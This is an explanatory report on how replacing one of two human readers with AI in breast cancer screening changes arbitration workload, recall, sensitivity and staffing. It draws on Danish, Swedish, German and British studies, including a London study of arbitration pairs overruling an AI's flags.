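# Arbitration and staffing when AI replaces one of two readers in breast screening

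## How double reading works and who settles disagreements

Breast cancer screening uses routine X-rays of women without symptoms to find cancers early, when treatment is more likely to succeed. Most European countries run an organised programme. Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, Denmark invites those aged 50 to 69 every two years, and Sweden invites those aged 40 to 74 every eighteen months to two years. Each woman usually has four X-ray images, or mammograms, with two views of each breast.

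In these programmes, two people normally read each woman's mammograms, a practice called double reading. If only one of them finds the images suspicious, arbitration determines whether the woman comes back for more tests. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

Screening services and researchers in Sweden, Denmark, the United Kingdom and elsewhere now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, mainly in two ways. With AI as second reader, the software replaces one of the two people, and the examination goes to arbitration if the software's assessment differs from the remaining reader's. With triage to single reading, the design of the Swedish MASAI trial, the software gives each examination a risk score that determines whether one person or two will read it, but the score does not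 count as a reading. Either way, the result depends on the human procedure around the software, which differs a good deal between countries.

### From the first read to recall

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes double reading in Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme. The first reader looks at the images, writes down an opinion, marks any suspicious area on a diagram and enters a decision in the programme's database. A second reader then reads the same images. If neither flags anything, the woman returns to routine screening and is invited again three years later.

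If only one reader flags the mammogram, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration. If both flag it, some centres recall the woman at once and others send her case to arbitration too. Recall means an appointment for further tests, typically more X-ray views, ultrasound and, if doubt remains, a biopsy. The arbitrators can either recall the woman or overrule whoever flagged the case and return her to routine screening.

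Most examinations don't go to arbitration. In the Region of Southern Denmark, the two readers agreed on 97.3% of mammograms (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*).

### The basic measures

The same Danish data cover 257,671 mammograms from 2014 to 2018. In rounded figures, for every 1,000 women screened once, the radiologists recalled 27, of whom six had breast cancer and 21 did not. Of the 973 women not recalled, two were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening was due, so eight of the 1,000 had cancer.

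The recall rate is 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%, and the cancer detection rate is 6 in 1,000. The two cancers found between screening rounds are interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the service recalled, is 6 of 8, or 75% (73.9% from the unrounded figures). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the service did not recall, is 971 of 992, or 97.9%. The positive predictive value of recall, the share of recalled women who had cancer, is 6 of 27, or 22%.

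Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. Elhakim and colleagues followed women for up to two years. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round. On that definition, ordinary double reading at two London centres had a sensitivity of only 48.0%. Many of the added cancers were ones no reader had recalled at the time. The two percentages therefore do not show that London's readers were worse than Denmark's.

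These measures are also used to assess individual readers. Under the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers review their own recall rate, positive predictive value and cancer detection rate at their annual appraisal.

### What the second reader adds

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for roughly every 2,300 second reads. The United Kingdom carries out about 2 million screening examinations a year, so at this rate 2 million second reads would find about 900 cancers that a single reader would miss.

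Other estimates are similar. The evidence review behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration detects 0.37 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms and reduces interval cancers from 2.2 to 1.7 per 1,000. In a Spanish programme, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* found 148 cancers among 28,636 women with double reading and 137 with single reading, a difference in detection rate that could easily be due to chance.

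The gain from a second reader was about twice as large in the Netherlands as in Spain. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 digital examinations in a region that recalled every woman flagged by either reader, without arbitration. The second reader raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Of the 612 women recalled only because the second reader flagged them, 82 (13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women flagged by the first reader. The lack of arbitration may account for part of the difference between the countries, since a panel that dismisses flagged women will sometimes dismiss a cancer, but the two programmes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

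Finding an additional cancer does not always clearly benefit the woman. In the Dutch data, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first reader caught. Some low-grade tumours would never have caused the woman problems, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

The effect on false positives is even less certain. Three studies pooled by the European Commission implied 10 fewer false positives per 1,000 women with double reading, while a separate set of four implied about 4 more. The reviewers rated the certainty of both results as low. Much of this evidence also dates from X-ray film, before digital mammography. Ten members of the guideline panel voted that the benefits of double reading were "small", and nine voted that they were "moderate".

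Double reading takes 2,000 reads per 1,000 women, plus any needed for arbitration. In the arm of the MASAI trial that used no AI, Lång and colleagues counted 83,231 reads for 40,024 women, including consensus meetings, or about 2,080 per 1,000.

### Whether the second reader knows the first opinion

In blinded double reading, the second reader does not see the first reader's decision. Southern Denmark uses blinded reading. The Skåne region of Sweden, where MASAI took place, uses unblinded reading. England has both. The programme's software can hide the first opinion behind the word "Entered", and the second reader can change that setting.

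Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second reading among 1,119,191 women screened in England between 2012 and 2014. The second reader was blinded for 34% of them. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screening, the probability that the second reader also flagged her was 74.7% if unblinded and 69.8% if blinded. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, the second reader flagged her about 2.3% of the time in either condition.

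A second reader who goes along with a doubtful flag turns a discordant case into an agreed one, and where only discordant cases go to arbitration, the woman is then recalled without further review. The final recall rate was higher with unblinded reading than with blinded reading (4.16% against 3.96%) and the positive predictive value was lower (20.6% against 22.1%), with no clear difference in cancers found. Differences between centres probably explain part of the gap, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, also flagged fewer women where the second reader was blinded. But recall was also lower with blinded reading within the six centres that used both conditions, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the choice of centre.

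### Who arbitrates, and what they know

The European Commission's guideline distinguishes consensus, in which the two readers discuss the case, from arbitration by a third reader. In practice, programmes mix the two, and "arbitration" here covers both. Germany has the most formal version, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes as a consensus conference.

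| Programme | Cases that go to arbitration | Who decides | What they know of the first two reads | Independence from those reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skåne, Sweden (Lång and colleagues) | Difficult or equivocal cases that a reader chooses to refer | Two radiologists, jointly | Not specified; the second reader has already seen the first opinion | Not specified |
| Southern Denmark (Elhakim and colleagues) | Discordant cases | The most experienced screening radiologist | Both decisions | Partial: the arbitrator may have been the second reader |
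| Germany (Eisemann and colleagues) | Every case with at least one flag | Both readers and at least one head radiologist | Both opinions, since both readers attend | None for two of the three |
| United Kingdom (Warren and colleagues; Cooper and colleagues) | Discordant cases only, or every flagged case | A third reader, or a group of two or more | Both decisions, with notes and diagrams | Full with a third reader; otherwise a matter of local practice |

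In Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, arbitrators know what the two readers thought before they decide, so arbitration is a review of those opinions rather than an independent third reading. The arbitrators may include one of the original readers, who has an opinion to defend. In Southern Denmark, the arbitrator sided with the second reader in 61% of arbitrated cases and with the first reader in 44% (a few cases count as both). The second reader there is usually a senior radiologist, and seniority may affect who agrees with whom. However, some of the 61% must be cases in which the second reader was also the arbitrator.

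In Eisemann and colleagues' German study, 10.9% of the 201,079 women whose readers did not use the AI viewer had their case discussed at a conference, and 3.8% were recalled. The conferences therefore decided against recall in about two-thirds of the cases they discussed. The format also depends on two people having read the images and being able to explain what they saw. If software replaced one of them, only one such person would take part.

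British services set their own arbitration policy, and Warren and colleagues had data from two London centres with different policies. Under ordinary double reading, the centre that arbitrated only discordant cases sent 3.9% of women to arbitration, while the centre that arbitrated every flagged case sent 11.3%. Yet they recalled almost the same share of women, 4.3% and 4.1% respectively. Readers at the second centre had flagged many more women, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the arbitration policy. That is plausible, because readers who know that colleagues will check every flag can flag more freely. A reader's flag therefore does not mean quite the same thing at the two centres, which makes it awkward to fit software with a fixed way of scoring into both.

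Denmark and Germany reserve a role in arbitration for senior readers. The NHS does this much less, and *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* lists taking part in arbitration or consensus among the requirements for image readers. These readers include radiologists (doctors who specialise in imaging), other doctors known as breast clinicians, and radiographers (who take the X-rays) with further training. All train at a nationally approved centre and take external tests of their reading. Cooper and colleagues give the minimum caseload as 5,000 mammograms a year.

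Radiographers have not always been allowed to arbitrate. *Breast screening* (2016), a short official document that has since been withdrawn, opened the role to them and allowed a single arbitrator or a small panel to decide a case. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) presented this as a further step in a longer policy of training radiographers for work that radiologists used to do. In practice, the choice of arbitrators also depends on who is available. Warren and colleagues note that at the London centres, the people who arbitrate together are those who happen to be working at the same time.

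*Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of consensus meetings at a unit in Northern Ireland. The meetings discussed 815 women whose two readers disagreed. The panel recalled 312 of them, and 40 had cancer. Without arbitration, the unit would have had to recall all 815 women, or trust one reader over the other and risk missing cancer in some of the 40.

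### What a mammography AI puts out

The Google mammography AI system that Warren and colleagues tested draws boxes around suspicious regions in the four standard images and gives each box a score. The highest box score becomes the score for the whole examination. The system flags the case if that score is above a threshold, also called the operating point. The arbitrators in the study saw the boxes that scored above the threshold but none of the scores, so they could not tell from the boxes whether a flag was borderline or near-certain.

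Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, works in a similar way. It scores suspicious regions from 1 to 98 and the whole examination on a scale up to 10. For MASAI, the supplier calibrated the scale so that each of its ten levels contained about a tenth of all examinations. Radiologists in the trial saw the score for every examination, but saw marks on the images only for levels 8 to 10, because too many marks could distract them or increase false alarms.

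Triage can use such a score almost unchanged, but an AI second reader has to give a yes or a no, and small shifts in the threshold change its answers a great deal. Transpara came without a threshold for independent reading, so Elhakim and colleagues set two of their own. No threshold matched the average first reader on both the share of mammograms flagged and the share of cancers caught. At 9.57, the software caught 63.7% of the cancers, the same as the first reader, but flagged 4.0% of the Danish mammograms. At 9.71, it flagged 2.7%, like the first reader, but caught only 58.6% of the cancers.

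There is no agreed way to choose the threshold at which the software flags a case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, in which some research teams kept the supplier's default and others set a value using earlier data. One team picked the value that would produce as many consensus discussions as before. The developer of the Google system tuned the threshold separately for each London centre, using 10,000 past cases from each. Choosing a threshold is in effect a staffing decision as well as a medical one, because somebody may have to arbitrate each additional case the software flags.

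### The shortage of readers

Programmes are considering replacing one reader with AI largely because they are short of staff. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. It also forecasts that 22% of radiologists with a special interest in breast imaging will retire.

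The headline figure covers consultants in every branch of radiology and leaves out the radiographers who read mammograms, so it does not measure the shortage of screening readers. The census gives 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people for the United Kingdom, 15.8 for Denmark and 27 for Sweden, but a country with plenty of radiologists can still be short of those who read mammograms. Lång and colleagues say double reading is hard to sustain partly because many countries are short of breast radiologists. Demand is also set to grow because, as Eisemann and colleagues point out, recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

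The shortage has already shaped policy in Denmark. Elhakim and colleagues report that the Danish Health Authority recommended replacing the radiologist who reads first with AI, provided studies show it is efficient.

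## Why an AI reader produces more disagreements

Replacing one of the two readers with software halves the number of ordinary reads but sends more cases to arbitration. The increase depends on how often the software flags a mammogram and how often the remaining reader flags the same one.

### Calculating the arbitration load

Let p be the share of mammograms that the first reader flags, q the share that the second reader flags, and b the share that both flag. The first reader alone flags p − b and the second alone flags q − b, so the discordant share is p + q − 2b. Adding b gives the share that at least one reader flags, p + q − b.

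The first formula gives the arbitration load where a service arbitrates only discordant cases, as in Southern Denmark. The second applies where a service arbitrates every flagged case, as in Germany. Norway's programme also usually arbitrates every flagged case, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (2026).

The figures in this example are invented:

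| Who reads | First reader flags (p) | Second reader flags (q) | Both flag (b) | Discordant cases | Cases with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4% | 4% | 2.5% | 3% | 5.5% |
| A person and an AI that flags twice as many | 4% | 8% | 2.5% | 7% | 9.5% |
| A person and an AI that flags equally many, with less overlap | 4% | 4% | 1.5% | 5% | 6.5% |

With the AI that flags 8%, the arbitration load grows by four percentage points under either rule. That is a 133% rise for a service that arbitrates only discordant cases, which starts from 3%, and a 73% rise for one that arbitrates every flagged case, which starts from 5.5%. The difference between rules can be larger in practice. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, arbitrations rose by 142% under the first rule and 22% under the second.

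In the last row, the AI flags no more mammograms than the person it replaced, but the discordant share still rises from 3% to 5% because the two readers flag fewer of the same mammograms. Each time they flag two different mammograms instead of the same one, two discordant cases replace one agreed case.

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two flag rates, so the formula gives a discordant share of at least the difference between the two rates. An AI that flags 8% of mammograms will disagree with a reader who flags 4% in at least 4% of cases, however accurate either is.

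The overlap is smaller partly because human readers compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, while some AI systems assess only the current images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five British services. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier images, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the AI flagged more than the first reader. Older images probably let human readers dismiss harmless features that have looked the same for years.

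Human readers also agree more often when the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, as Cooper and colleagues found in England. An AI that reads independently is not influenced by that opinion, so using it to replace an unblinded second reader removes some of the agreement that kept cases out of arbitration.

### The effect of the threshold

Elhakim and colleagues estimated the effect of the threshold in Southern Denmark by replacing the first reader's decisions with Transpara's and keeping the second reader's original decisions. They applied two thresholds they had set, 9.57 (sensitive) and 9.71 (specific). This design still counts as using AI as a second reader because the software supplies one of the two opinions.

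| | Two radiologists | AI at the sensitive threshold | AI at the specific threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the first reader or AI flagged | 2.7% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Arbitration rate | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.0% | 18.1% | 22.0% |

At the sensitive threshold, the simulated service detected 46 more cancers but also had 5,831 (78%) more arbitrations and 1,708 (25%) more recalls. At the specific threshold, only the arbitration rate changed significantly, with 2,841 (38%) more arbitrations.

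The result at the specific threshold resembles the last row of the invented example. The AI flagged the same share of mammograms as the first reader, so the additional disagreements must come from a smaller overlap with the second reader. Discordant cases rose by 1.1 percentage points, so by the formula the overlap shrank by about 0.55 points, or roughly 1,400 mammograms.

Moving from the specific to the sensitive threshold added about 3,500 flags and 2,990 arbitrations. The same formula implies that the second reader had also flagged fewer than one in ten of those additional mammograms, so nearly every extra flag sent another case to arbitration.

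The AI and the first reader also caught different cancers. At the sensitive threshold, each flagged 1,301 of the 2,041 cancers. The AI flagged 139 interval cancers and the first reader only 39, but the AI flagged 100 fewer screen-detected cancers. That second comparison is biased towards the radiologists, because a cancer counted as screen-detected only if a radiologist had flagged it.

An AI threshold that suits older mammograms may not suit newer ones. Kelly and colleagues first estimated, from mammograms taken mostly in 2016, that replacing the second reader with AI would raise arbitration reads from 7,740 to 12,408 (60%). They then ran the AI alongside routine screening at two London services in 2023 and 2024, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of mammograms at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Even if the AI had flagged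 every case the first readers did, the two would have disagreed on at least 7% of cases at each service.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, partly to keep the predicted arbitration load within a set limit. The AI then flagged 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, while the first readers flagged 4.7% at both. Kelly and colleagues attribute the initial excess to changes since 2016, including newer X-ray machines and readers flagging less often. In their older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of images from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from its predecessor. New X-ray equipment may therefore increase a service's arbitration load even if the AI is unchanged.

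A higher threshold need not miss many cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which an AI read mammograms in addition to the usual human readers and sent 1,345 more cases to arbitration. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. A more specific threshold would have sent 896 cases and still flagged ten of the 11 cancers. Because there were so few cancers, this is only a rough estimate of how many a higher threshold would miss.

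### Which reader the AI replaces

In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) returned to the Southern Danish data with a different product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which scores each examination from 0% to 100%. They used 249,402 mammograms to simulate three designs, each of which roughly halved the number of human reads.

In the first two designs, the AI replaced either the first or the second reader, with the same threshold of about 81%. In the third, it replaced both readers for some women, sending those with scores below about 3% back to routine screening and recalling those with scores above about 95%. Two radiologists read the remaining half in the usual way. By contrast, in the triage to single reading that MASAI tested, at least one person reads every mammogram.

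| Simulated design | Change in arbitration rate | Change in sensitivity | Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms (6.03 with two radiologists) | Change in human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the first reader | +0.99 points | No significant change | 6.09 | −48.8% |
| AI replaces the second reader | +1.22 points | −1.58 points | 5.91 | −48.7% |
| AI decides alone at the lowest and highest scores | −0.88 points | +1.33 points | 6.14 | −49.7% |

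Replacing the second reader lost about 32 of the 2,033 cancers. The second readers in Southern Denmark were more experienced than the first readers and did better on every measure of accuracy, so this design removed the stronger human reader. It also produced 2.2% fewer recalls.

The third design looks best in the table, and its arbitration rate fell because two people read only half the mammograms, so they could not disagree about the rest. But it had the software recall women whose images no radiologist had read, which Danish guidelines do not allow. In *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Elhakim called replacing the first reader the more feasible choice and said that work to introduce AI into clinical screening was under way.

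The difference between the first two designs depends on who does the remaining human reading. In the simulation, replacing the first reader left all of it to the second readers, most of them senior. Their reading load would not fall, and the most experienced radiologist would have more cases to arbitrate. A service that shared the remaining reads among all its radiologists would probably get a result between those of the two designs. Elhakim and colleagues note that introducing AI could change which radiologists take which role, and they criticise earlier studies for not reporting the experience of the reader whom the AI replaced.

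### How studies simulated arbitration

Retrospective studies can show how many disagreements an AI would have caused, but not how they would have been resolved. The records contain arbitration decisions only for cases that went to arbitration at the time. If both radiologists cleared a woman and the AI flags her mammogram years later, the researchers have to supply the missing decision.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI called Mia as the second reader on 275,900 past screening examinations from Britain and Hungary. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed Mia. When Mia disagreed with the original first reader, the researchers used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's decision.

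Under this rule, every disagreement between the AI and the first reader ends as the case did in real life, so the AI can change a woman's outcome only when it agrees with the first reader. If the two human readers had disagreed, the simulation uses the original arbitration decision. If they had agreed without arbitration, it uses their shared decision, which always overrules the AI.

The arbitration rate in the study rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the additional arbitrations could not change any result. Mia flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but the simulated service recalled only 27 of those 111 women, and only 37 of the 177 women whose next-round cancers Mia had flagged. Because the simulation was set up to dismiss the AI's additional flags, the fact that the British recall rate stayed at 3.8% is not evidence that real arbitrators would have dismissed them.

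Sharma and colleagues acknowledge much of this and describe their cancer detection figures as a probable lower bound, because real arbitrators see more information than a second reader and might have recalled some of the women who were not recalled in the simulation. Real arbitrators might also have recalled more healthy women. The study's estimate of the work saved depends less on these outcomes, but it does depend on how long an arbitration takes. It was 44.8% if an arbitration took as long as an ordinary read and 30.0% if it took four times as long.

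According to the 2024 Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues, Marinovich, Wylie and colleagues (2023) also applied old second-reader decisions in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*. The Danish researchers object that this makes the results of screening with AI too similar to those of ordinary double reading. In both of their own studies, when a disagreement had no old arbitration decision, they instead simulated an arbitrator with about the same sensitivity and specificity as the real one.

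Applying the arbitrator's past success rate to cancers that only the AI flagged lets those flags affect the simulated outcome, but it probably overstates how many cancers arbitration would find. That rate comes from cancers that at least one radiologist had found suspicious. Cancers that both radiologists missed are likely to be harder to see, and a third radiologist may well miss them too.

The choice of method greatly affects how many women with interval cancers are recalled. In the 2023 Danish study, the AI flagged 139 interval cancers at the sensitive threshold, and the simulated service recalled 130 women with interval cancers, compared with 30 under ordinary double reading. Some of the 130 may be women whom only the second reader flagged. Even so, the British and Hungarian result was very different: about three-quarters of the interval cancers that the AI flagged were not recalled in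 the end. Different products and populations could explain part of the gap, but the rules for settling disagreements push the two results in opposite directions.

Some of the 130 would also count as successes even though the AI had marked the wrong place. Elhakim and colleagues counted a recall as correct if the woman developed cancer before her next screening, without checking where the AI had placed its mark. They cite earlier work that tested an older version of Transpara on interval cancers that radiologists had missed or that showed only minimal signs. Of the cancers it marked, the software located only 58% correctly. A real arbitrator who saw a mark on healthy tissue might reasonably have sent the woman home.

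A third option is to leave the outcome open and report a range, as *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) does for some results from 122,969 Norwegian examinations. In one scenario, the AI dismissed examinations with low scores and two radiologists read the rest. The service would have found cancer in 0.60% of examinations, or in up to 0.63% if it had caught every interval cancer that reached a consensus meeting. Ordinary double reading found cancer in 0.61%, so the uncertainty about those meetings was larger than the difference between the two ways of reading.

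If no radiologist flagged a woman, the records also don't reliably show whether she had cancer at the time, because she had no further tests. A cancer found two years later may have been visible on the original mammogram or may have grown since. If she stopped attending screening, a small tumour that the AI correctly flagged may be counted as a false alarm.

Old decisions also can't show how people respond to a different mix of cases. At the consensus meetings in Northern Ireland that Robinson and Johnston reviewed, about one in 20 of the women discussed had cancer. In GEMINI, the additional arbitrations found one cancer for every 122 cases. The senior readers there dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms. Arbitrators who see many such false alarms may start to dismiss the AI's flags too readily, while others may defer to the AI. A simulation that gives the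 arbitrator a fixed accuracy doesn't account for either response.

Researchers have since used real arbitrators' decisions instead of these assumptions, in live trials and in reader studies on old mammograms. For example, Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate cases, many of which an AI had flagged but neither original reader had.

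## What British arbitration pairs did when the second reader was an AI

In the study by Warren and colleagues, 22 readers made 8,732 arbitration decisions on mammograms from two London centres. They had the opinions of two human readers in some cases, and of one human reader and Google's AI in others. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months, so they could count how often the arbitrators overruled the AI when it was right. The study is part of the publicly funded Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) project. Several of the researchers work for Google.

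### How the study worked

Warren and colleagues selected 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each centre, most of whom were screened in 2016. The centres' own databases lacked some interval cancers, so the researchers added cases from other years to match national records. The AI could not process the mammograms of 4,354 women (8.7%), and another 44 had incomplete or conflicting records. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 had cancer. The service had found 352 of these cancers at the original screening, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were next-round cancers.

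Every woman was included in both arms of the study. The human arm used both readers' original decisions, while the AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Both arms followed each centre's usual arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated cases where the two decisions differed, and centre 2 arbitrated every flagged case. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, and the same woman could be counted in both.

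Nine radiologists from centre 1 took part, along with nine radiologists and four consultant radiographers from centre 2. They worked in pairs, outside normal hours, on batches of ten that mixed cases from both arms. The pairs changed from session to session, as they do in the clinic.

For each case, the pair first looked at the current mammograms and any available images from the previous screening round, which gave them a chance to form their own view before seeing the earlier opinions. In the human arm, they then saw anonymised copies of both readers' notes and diagrams. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes, which came without scores.

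The pair agreed on a suspicion level from 1 to 5 for each breast, with 3 or more meaning recall, and drew a box around any area that needed further tests. They also recorded whether the earlier mammograms had changed their decision and, in the AI arm, how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment.

Google trained the arbitrators as it would for a real installation, with a ten-minute video and 100 cases from another centre. Each case showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where it was. The arbitrators also practised with the study software on 28 cases. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, so the results come almost entirely from people who were new to it.

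ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), the project's entry in a public trial registry, calls the exercise "simulated usage" of the AI. The decisions did not affect anyone's care, unlike those in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD. The arbitrators could also tell which cases involved the AI. For 954 women, the copied notes gave a reader's opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. Excluding them did not change the main result.

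### Accuracy after arbitration

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm recalled 356 of the 723 women with cancer, compared with 347 in the human arm. It also recalled about three fewer of every 1,000 women without cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity both met the test for noninferiority, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. Five points was a very generous margin for specificity, since it would have allowed about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women in a service that recalled only 42 per 1,000 in total. Specificity did not fall, so the wide margin did not affect the result, but Warren and colleagues suggest that future studies consider separate margins for the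 two measures.

Sensitivity looks low because the original screening found only 352 of the 723 cancers. Among those screen-detected cancers, sensitivity was 92.3% in the AI arm and 92.6% in the human arm. As in the Danish data, this comparison favours the human readers.

The human arm also shows how much arbitration depends on who does it. The pairs dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the service had found at the time, even though they had copies of the original readers' notes. They also recalled 21 women whose cancers the service had diagnosed only later. Given this much variation, a difference of nine cancers between the arms means little.

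The improvement in specificity came entirely from centre 1, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. Centre 2 recalled about the same share of women in both arms. The arbitration rule probably explains the difference. Centre 1 recalls women without arbitration if both readers flag them, and its second readers could see the first reader's opinion. Judging from the published figures, both human readers flagged about 750 women there, while the first reader and the AI both flagged only about 360. More of the first reader's doubtful flags therefore went to an arbitration pair, who could dismiss them. If this explanation is right, the gain came as much from extra human review as from the AI's accuracy.

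The mix of machines at the two centres isn't representative of the British programme. Hologic machines make up 52% of the programme's machines, but they produced almost all the images at centre 1 and 88% of those at centre 2. On images from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm, but this is based on only 35 cancers. Kelly and colleagues, whose study included a service that used only Siemens machines, found similar AI performance across manufacturers.

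### How many early detections survived arbitration

Kelly and colleagues tested the same AI without arbitrators in a companion study of five British services. On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers. Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of cancers with at least one flag by 18% to 20%, depending on the arbitration rule.

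In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, Imperial College London's announcement of both studies, O'Hare writes that the AI produced significantly fewer false positives. That was true for women attending for the first time, but across all women the AI flagged more than the first reader did (6.5% against 5.5%).

The London arbitration study shows what happened to the additional flags on women with cancer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Warren and colleagues published.

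| Type of cancer | Total | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

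Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 17% more cancers than the human arm, much as in the companion study. After arbitration, its lead was less than 3%.

Nearly all of the loss was among interval and next-round cancers, which screening could have found earlier. The AI arm flagged 73 more of these cancers than the human arm, but the pairs recalled only ten more, nine of them at centre 1. At centre 2, where the pairs reviewed every flag, the AI arm flagged 34 more of these cancers, and the pairs recalled only one more.

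The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer (13 screen-detected, 28 interval and 52 next-round cancers). They also overruled it on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged. Warren and colleagues call this a very good job on a hard task, since 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

The AI had flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%. They overruled its flags on healthy women about as often, but overruled only about 4% of its flags on screen-detected cancers. The pairs could recognise the cancers that human readers had caught in the past, but had little success telling interval and next-round cancers from false alarms.

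In Google's own account of the two studies, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) say that arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI on the 93 women. They call for research on building experts' trust in the system and making its results easier to explain. But if the pairs had trusted the AI enough to accept every flag they overruled, they would have recalled 2,400 more women, raising the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%. Of those 2,400 women, 93 had cancer, or one in 26, compared with one in five of the women the pairs did recall in the AI arm.

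It is also unclear how much the women would have gained. Kelly and colleagues found that 93% of the cancers flagged only when the AI was one of the readers were "high risk", but they counted every invasive cancer as high risk, including the lowest grade. Earlier diagnosis could matter a great deal for a fast-growing tumour and very little for one that would have grown slowly until the next screening.

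### Why the pairs overruled correct flags

In many cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong location. Specialists outside the arbitration exercise had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For interval and next-round cancers, they marked where the tumour later appeared.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
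| The cancer, and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row (43%), the AI had drawn a box around healthy tissue, and the pair reasonably saw no cancer in it. Recalling these women might still have helped some of them, because further tests can cover more than the marked spot. In the companion study, the AI marked the correct breast for 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the exact spot for only 58%. Wrong locations cannot explain the pair's decisions about the other 48 women, for whom the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer.

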